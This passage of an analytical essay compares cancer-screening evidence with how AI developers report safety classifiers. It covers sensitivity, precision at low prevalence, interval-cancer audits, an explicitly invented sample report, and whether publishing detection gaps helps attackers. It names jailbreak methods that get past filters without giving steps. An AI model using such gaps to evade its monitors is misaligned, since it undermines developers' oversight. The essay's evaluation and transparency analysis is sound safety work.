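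STARD tells researchers what to report, while a tool called QUADAS-2 helps readers judge whether a study is biased. NICE's *Appendix F* reproduces its questions, which cover patient selection, the test, the reference standard, and the flow of patients through the study. Several would expose problems in the evidence on safety classifiers:

- Did the study avoid a case-control design, in which researchers select known patients and healthy people separately? Most safety benchmarks do the equivalent with attacks and harmless prompts.
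- Did every patient receive the reference standard? A developer that labels only flagged exchanges has to answer no, and its detection rate will suffer from verification bias.
- Did the study take a random or consecutive sample? Anthropic drew examples for its vulnerability-finding tests from traffic that its probes had already flagged.

*QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026) replaces this tool. Reviewers now judge each estimate separately instead of giving a whole study one rating, which suits system cards because they mix strong and weak evidence. Reviewers also have to describe an ideal trial before they judge the real one. For a safety classifier, that trial might use a large random sample of live exchanges, labelled by experts who can't see the classifier's scores.

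### Mammography in counts

Breast cancer screening provides an example of fuller reporting. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system was used to choose whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and to help them detect cancers.

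The trial gives sensitivity, specificity and the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The other figures in this table follow from these by arithmetic.

| Per 1,000 women screened | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | about 6.4 | about 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |
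| False alarms | about 15 | about 15 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Precision | about 30% | about 25% |

With AI, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 80.5% / 1.5%, or about 54. The odds of cancer start at about 1 to 125 and rise to about 0.43 to 1, which is a 30% chance. The likelihood ratio for a negative result is the miss rate divided by the specificity, about 0.2 here, so a normal mammogram cuts the odds to about a fifth of what they were.

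A likelihood ratio is convenient to publish because readers can combine it with their own prevalence. A hospital that uses a chatbot through an API could do this for its own traffic, as long as the classifier's error rates were the same there.

The trial covers a single screening round, but women go back for decades. Trentham-Dietz, Chapman and colleagues (2024) used six computer models to estimate what happens if 1,000 American women have a 3D mammogram every two years from age 40 to 74:

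| Outcome per 1,000 women over a lifetime | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Deaths from breast cancer averted | 8.2 |
| False alarms | 1,376 |
| Biopsies that find no cancer | 201 |
| Overdiagnosed cancers | 14 |

Screening produces about 168 false alarms for each death averted. Starting at 40 instead of 50 averts 1.3 more deaths but adds 503 false alarms, or about 387 for each extra death averted. As with the broad and strict filters, extending a programme can add many more false alarms per success than the programme produces on average.

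Overdiagnosed cancers are real cancers that no one would ever have found without screening. They count as true positives, but treating them doesn't help the patient. A safety classifier has the same problem when it correctly flags a request for a weapon recipe from someone who would never have built the weapon. That flag counts as a success when measuring precision, but not when estimating attacks averted.

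A woman's chance of having had at least one false alarm grows with each mammogram. *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* estimates that over ten years it reaches 49.6% with annual 3D mammograms and 35.7% with one every two years. The rates per mammogram were 6.8% and 8.5%, respectively. If errors were independent, those rates would give 50.5% and 35.9%, so compounding the rate per test works well for mammograms. This method can mislead when false alarms cluster, as they did with Raghav's detector, so a developer should count affected accounts directly.

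Countries also choose different operating points. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives recall rates of 10–12% per round in the United States and roughly 3–7% in organised European programmes. *Risk of breast cancer after false‐positive results in mammographic screening* puts the risk of at least one false alarm at 20% over ten screenings in Europe, and at 42% over only about five screenings in the US (one every two years for ten years). The women screened and the equipment also differ. Readers can see the trade-off only because programmes publish these figures.

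### Interval cancers as an audit of misses

Cancers missed at screening go unnoticed at the time, but many soon cause symptoms. Doctors can then recheck the earlier mammogram to see whether a radiologist overlooked something or the tumour wasn't yet visible.

An AI developer could do the same when it learns of a missed attack from a police inquiry, a security researcher or a news story. It would look up the exchange and record what the classifier did. If the score was below the threshold, the classifier missed the attack. If the classifier flagged the exchange and a reviewer dismissed it, the reviewer made the error. The Tumbler Ridge account belongs in neither group, because OpenAI flagged and banned it. The Amazon researchers' technique for getting Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities would count as a miss under the rules at the time.

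The developer needs records to do this. The Swedish trial followed women for two years, but Anthropic said it would keep traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days. If the company deletes an unflagged exchange after that, it can't review the exchange when an attack surfaces six months later. Keeping only the classifier's scores for longer would be less intrusive than keeping the text, but the scores are harder to interpret without it.

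Known misses are also only a small part of the total. A woman with a growing tumour usually sees a doctor eventually, but someone who gets a dangerous answer and does nothing with it may never be noticed. Suppose only one missed attack in 100 is ever discovered, and the developer learns of three. The best estimate is then 300 misses, but chance alone makes anything from about 60 to 880 plausible. The one in 100 is itself a guess, so a developer should publish the three cases but not use them to calculate a detection rate.

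Small numbers of misses also make versions hard to compare. The Swedish trial had more than 50,000 women in each group, but only roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Gommers and colleagues could show that AI was not more than 20% worse, which was the trial's aim, but not that it reduced interval cancers. A developer with three or four known misses has far too few to show that its new classifier misses less.

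The trial's sensitivity figures can also mislead. AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, consistent with the 29% increase that Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening found, so it rises when screening finds cancers that would not have surfaced within two years, even though finding them does not reduce the number of interval cancers. Some of those extra cancers may be well worth finding early, while others may be overdiagnosed.

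A developer's detection rate can rise in the same way. Suppose a classifier catches 60 attacks and misses 20, for a detection rate of 75%. If reviewers start counting another 40 flagged exchanges as attacks, the rate rises to 83%, although the same 20 attacks still get through. If developers reported the number of misses beside the detection rate, readers could see that it had not changed.

### Whether to screen at all

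An accurate test doesn't by itself justify screening. In 1968, Wilson and Jungner set out ten principles of screening for the World Health Organization, and health authorities still use them in some form. The disease should be an important problem with a recognisable early stage, and doctors should understand how it develops. There should be a suitable test that people find acceptable, an accepted treatment, facilities to provide it, and an agreed policy on whom to treat. The cost should be reasonable compared with other medical spending, and screening should be ongoing.

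A filter for biological weapons meets some of these criteria. The harm could be enormous, and developers have a simple "treatment" in withholding the answer. The criterion that the problem's development be understood is less well met, because nobody knows how often a dangerous question leads to an attack. Whether users accept the filter depends on how many harmless questions it blocks, and biologists had good reason to object to Fable 5's first version.

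Scanning conversations for threats of violence does even worse. OpenAI's staff disagreed about whether to report the Tumbler Ridge account, so there was no agreed policy on whom to "treat". The scans could find worrying accounts, but nobody had good evidence on whether a ban, a warning or a police visit would prevent violence, and a more accurate classifier wouldn't provide it.

In the US, an expert panel called the Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) makes this judgment for screening programmes. Its *Breast Cancer* (2024) concludes with moderate certainty that mammograms every two years have a moderate net benefit for women aged 40 to 74. For women aged 75 or older, it finds the evidence insufficient to recommend for or against screening, because no randomised trial has included women of that age. More than half of women in this older group still reported a recent mammogram.

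Developers rarely report "insufficient evidence" for their filters, though it would often be accurate. They could gather better evidence by randomly assigning accounts to the old or new version of a classifier, as the Swedish trial did with women. This would be hard to defend if one version might let through help with a weapon. It would be easier to defend for requests in the "safety margin", where the developer already believes that nearly all requests are harmless and mainly needs to know how much the blocks harm users.

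### A sample report for a safety classifier

The next table applies these ideas to an imaginary classifier. **Every number in it is invented.**

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Help with biological weapons in a public chatbot. Flagged requests go to a weaker model. |
| Unit and period | One exchange. 2 billion exchanges from 20 million accounts in three months. |
| Flag rate | 0.05% of exchanges. 2% of accounts had at least one flag. |
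| Counts per million exchanges | 60 true alarms, 440 false alarms, 20 misses, 999,480 correct passes |
| False-positive rate | 0.044% (95% interval 0.043–0.045%). Experts reviewed 1,000 random flags and found 120 attacks. |
| False alarms in the safety margin | 250 of the 440. Without them, the false-positive rate is 0.019%. |
| Detection rate in live traffic | 75% (61–86%). Reviewers also read 500,000 random unflagged exchanges and found 10 attacks. |
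| Detection rate in tests | 94% (92–96%), on 500 recorded jailbreaks |
| Precision | 12% (10–14%) at the measured prevalence of 0.008%. With the same error rates, 1.7% at 0.001% and 46% at 0.05%. |
| False-positive rate by group | 6% for life scientists, who send 0.5% of exchanges, and 0.014% for everyone else, based on a voluntary survey |
| Attacks that surfaced later | 4 from earlier periods. The classifier missed 3, and a reviewer wrongly dismissed the other. |
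| Appeals | 3,000 decided, 2,100 upheld |
| Changes since the last version | Flags fell from 900 to 500 per million. A new rule allowing more virology explains 250 of the 400, and retraining explains the rest. On the same stored traffic, under the new rules, detection fell from 77% to 75%. |

The row of counts contains the same information as a two-by-two table, in the form people find easiest to use. It shows that about seven in eight alarms are false and that the classifier misses one in four attacks.

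Developers should also report the source of each rate. The classifier detects 94% of recorded jailbreaks but only 75% of attacks in live traffic, and a developer could truthfully publish only the first figure. The 75% figure has a wide interval because it depends on ten missed attacks. It also leaves out attacks that the reviewers failed to recognise, so the true detection rate could fall below the interval.

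Anthropic's use of "false positive" is ambiguous, so the safety margin has its own row. A virologist can count the 250 blocks in that row as errors even though they followed the rules, while someone checking whether the classifier works as designed can leave them out.

The precision figures for other prevalences help business customers, whose traffic may contain far fewer attacks than the public chatbot's. If 0.001% of a customer's exchanges contain attacks, it should expect about 59 in 60 flags to be false.

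The group figures affect the interpretation more than any other row. Life scientists send one exchange in 200 but get about two thirds of the false alarms, so the overall rate of 0.044% understates their rate and overstates the rate for everyone else.

Appeals are the weakest evidence in the table because the developer decided only 3,000 of them, compared with about 880,000 false alarms. Reviewers upheld 70% of those appeals. The appeal figures are still worth publishing because they show how few users sought a remedy and how many got one.

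The last row separates a change in the rules from a change in the classifier, a distinction Anthropic didn't make for Fable 5.1. Running both versions on the same stored traffic also means that a shift in what users ask won't be mistaken for an improvement.

### Existing rules and recommendations

Abbasi and colleagues, who tested detectors of hijacked agents, make seven recommendations for future evaluations:

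- Report precision at a fixed threshold for stated prevalences, such as 1% to 10%, alongside AUROC and a version of average precision that takes prevalence into account.
- State which harmless items a precision figure is based on, and give the false-positive rate for each type and the detection rate for each kind of attack.
- Report how many of the tools in the test also appeared in training, and include a test with many new tools.
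- Set thresholds without looking at the test data, and report how they hold up.
- Check whether a simple word-based detector can solve the benchmark, and change any cues that an attacker controls.
- When testing a detector on a new benchmark, check that a detector trained on that benchmark can solve it, and state how failed attacks are labelled.
- Evaluate monitors that are already on the market in the same way.

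This list deals more strictly than the sample report with the ways a test can mislead. Following the fifth recommendation would have exposed the detector that did well by recognising the token "2026". But the list is meant for researchers working with benchmarks, so it doesn't cover appeals, users who get repeated false alarms, or attacks that surface later. Its suggested prevalences would also be far too high for many chatbots. At 1% prevalence, the imaginary classifier would have a precision of about 95%.

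*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) proposes four measures for defences against impersonation with faked video or voices: the share of attacks prevented, the share of honest calls that proceed undisturbed, precision at stated base rates, and how long before the victim's decision the defence acts. In the paper's example, the precision of a single defence falls from 47.6% when 1% of calls are attacks to 0.9% when 0.01% are.

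Ho and colleagues also propose measuring timing, which matters for any classifier that reads a conversation as it unfolds. A correct flag is useless if it comes after the model has given the dangerous answer. They also want a comparison group with no defence, because some of the attacked models would have refused anyway. The proposal is conceptual, and no one has yet built the benchmark it describes.

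In *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) describe RARE25, a competition they ran to detect early cancer in images of the oesophagus. Eleven teams submitted systems, and the ranking depended on precision at the threshold that catches 90% of cancers.

About 12% of the test images showed early cancer. On the full set, the best system had an AUROC of 0.92 and a precision of 32%. The organisers then repeatedly resampled the images so that there was one cancer for every 100 normal images, closer to what doctors see in practice, and the best system's typical precision fell to 3.5%. The winner had the best average precision on the full set, but another team had the best at the realistic prevalence, so a test with too many positives can also mislead a buyer about which system to choose.

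The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further in that it is legally binding. Online services that moderate content must publish regular reports that include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Online platforms must also report how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed. The largest platforms must break accuracy down by official EU language. But the Act doesn't define accuracy, so Wei and colleagues argued that it should mean precision and recall. Legislators wrote the Act mainly for services that host or transmit users' content, so it may not cover filters on private conversations with a chatbot.

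Recent system cards report a lot about attacks but little about false alarms in deployment. The table compares these approaches with the sample report.

| | Abbasi and colleagues | Ho and colleagues | Jaspers and colleagues | Digital Services Act | Anthropic on Fable 5 and 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate in real use | No | No | No | Counts of moderation decisions | "Under 5%" of sessions |
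| False-positive rate | By type of harmless item | As honest calls undisturbed | Only implied | "Error rate", undefined | Mostly relative changes |
| Detection rate | By type of attack | As attacks prevented | Fixed at 90% | "Accuracy", undefined | On tests |
| Precision at stated prevalence | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Results by group of users | No | By language and setting | No | By language, for the largest platforms | Fall in fallbacks by product |
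| Misses that surface later | No | Through incident reports | No | No | Individual cases |
| Appeals upheld | No | No | No | Yes | Not for fallbacks |

The research proposals cover precision and the law covers appeals, but neither covers both. A developer could fill in most of the sample report by combining them. The developer would mainly need to add a random sample of unflagged traffic and a count of affected accounts.

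### Where the medical comparison breaks down

A safety classifier's detection rate can go out of date faster than a cancer screening test's, because attackers can learn from published reports and reword prompts that fail. The Swedish trial measured sensitivity in women who joined in 2021 and 2022, and its results were still useful in 2026. A classifier's detection rate can collapse in a day if someone publishes a new jailbreak. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the defence fixed and testing it against new attacks. A developer should also state when it measured its detection rate and report how long skilled testers take to get past the filter, as Clymer and colleagues suggest.

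Doctors also have better ways to check a result than classifier developers do. A biopsy provides evidence that a mammogram doesn't, although it can be wrong, and Bossuyt and colleagues define a reference standard only as the best method available. A reviewer who rereads a flagged conversation mostly has the same text that the classifier processed. They can judge whether the text breaks the rules, but often can't tell whether the user is writing a novel or planning a murder.

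Developers should therefore define a "true alarm" as an exchange that breaks a stated rule, unless they have evidence about what the user intended. They should also report how often reviewers agree. Suppose two experts each read the 1,000 sampled flags from the invented report, and one finds 80 attacks and the other finds 160. Precision is then between 8% and 16%, a wider range than the sampling interval of 10% to 14%. Sampling more flags would narrow that interval but would not resolve the disagreement between the experts.

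The most important difference between medical screening and safety filters is who benefits. A woman who has a mammogram risks a false alarm in return for a chance that screening will save her own life. She can weigh the 8.2 deaths averted against the 1,376 false alarms and decline. A biologist who gets a weaker answer because of a filter usually can't opt out, and almost all of the benefit goes to people who might otherwise die in an attack.

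Screening blood donors is a closer comparison to safety classifiers because the test protects the recipient rather than the donor. Blood services can accept many false alarms because a rejected donor loses little. The comparison supports broad filters when the fallback is nearly as good as the main model, but not when a false alarm stops someone's work or leads to a ban. Because the people affected by errors can't weigh the trade-off themselves, developers have more reason than doctors to publish error rates by group and to offer appeals.

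### Would publishing the figures help attackers?

A developer can object that a detailed report would help people get past its filters, and this is a serious worry for some of the rows. A table of detection rates by type of attack would have shown attackers that ActorAttack gets past Llama Guard 3 more often than GCG does. Attackers can find such gaps by experimenting, but if the developer bans accounts after a few flags, each experiment risks losing an account. The report would let them find the gaps without taking that risk.

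Comparable reports from several developers could also show attackers which model has the weakest filter. Even an overall detection rate would help them, so the objection applies to more than technical details. But customers and governments need the same comparison to put pressure on the developer with the weakest filter.

The objection is much less convincing for false alarms. An attacker learns almost nothing useful from the share of biologists' questions that a filter wrongly blocks, the number of appeals upheld, or the share of accounts with a flag. Anyone can calculate the detection rate from precision, prevalence and the flag rate together, but an attacker can infer little about it from precision without both of the other figures. A cautious developer could therefore publish the flag rate and precision, and give prevalence only as a broad range.

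A developer could also wait to describe a missed attack until a new classifier blocks it. Security researchers commonly take a similar approach, telling a company about a flaw privately and publishing it after the company has had time to fix it. Waiting works for individual techniques, but not for a weakness that the developer doesn't know how to fix.

A developer could give its full figures, including those it does not publish, to an auditor who keeps them confidential. The auditor would need access to a random sample of traffic, including unflagged exchanges, as well as to the finished classifier. The auditor could then publish whether the detection rate is above a stated minimum, how uncertain that rate is, and whether the developer's public figures are accurate. Government institutes already test some filters before release, so some of the expertise exists.

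Access to private conversations would be the hardest part to arrange. An auditor could work inside the developer's systems and take away only counts, but users may still object to more people reading their messages. The auditor also has to be free to publish an unfavourable verdict. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards for Fable 5, the public learned its opinion from Anthropic's account. A confidential audit would be more convincing if the auditor published its own conclusions and agreed with the developer beforehand which figures to withhold.
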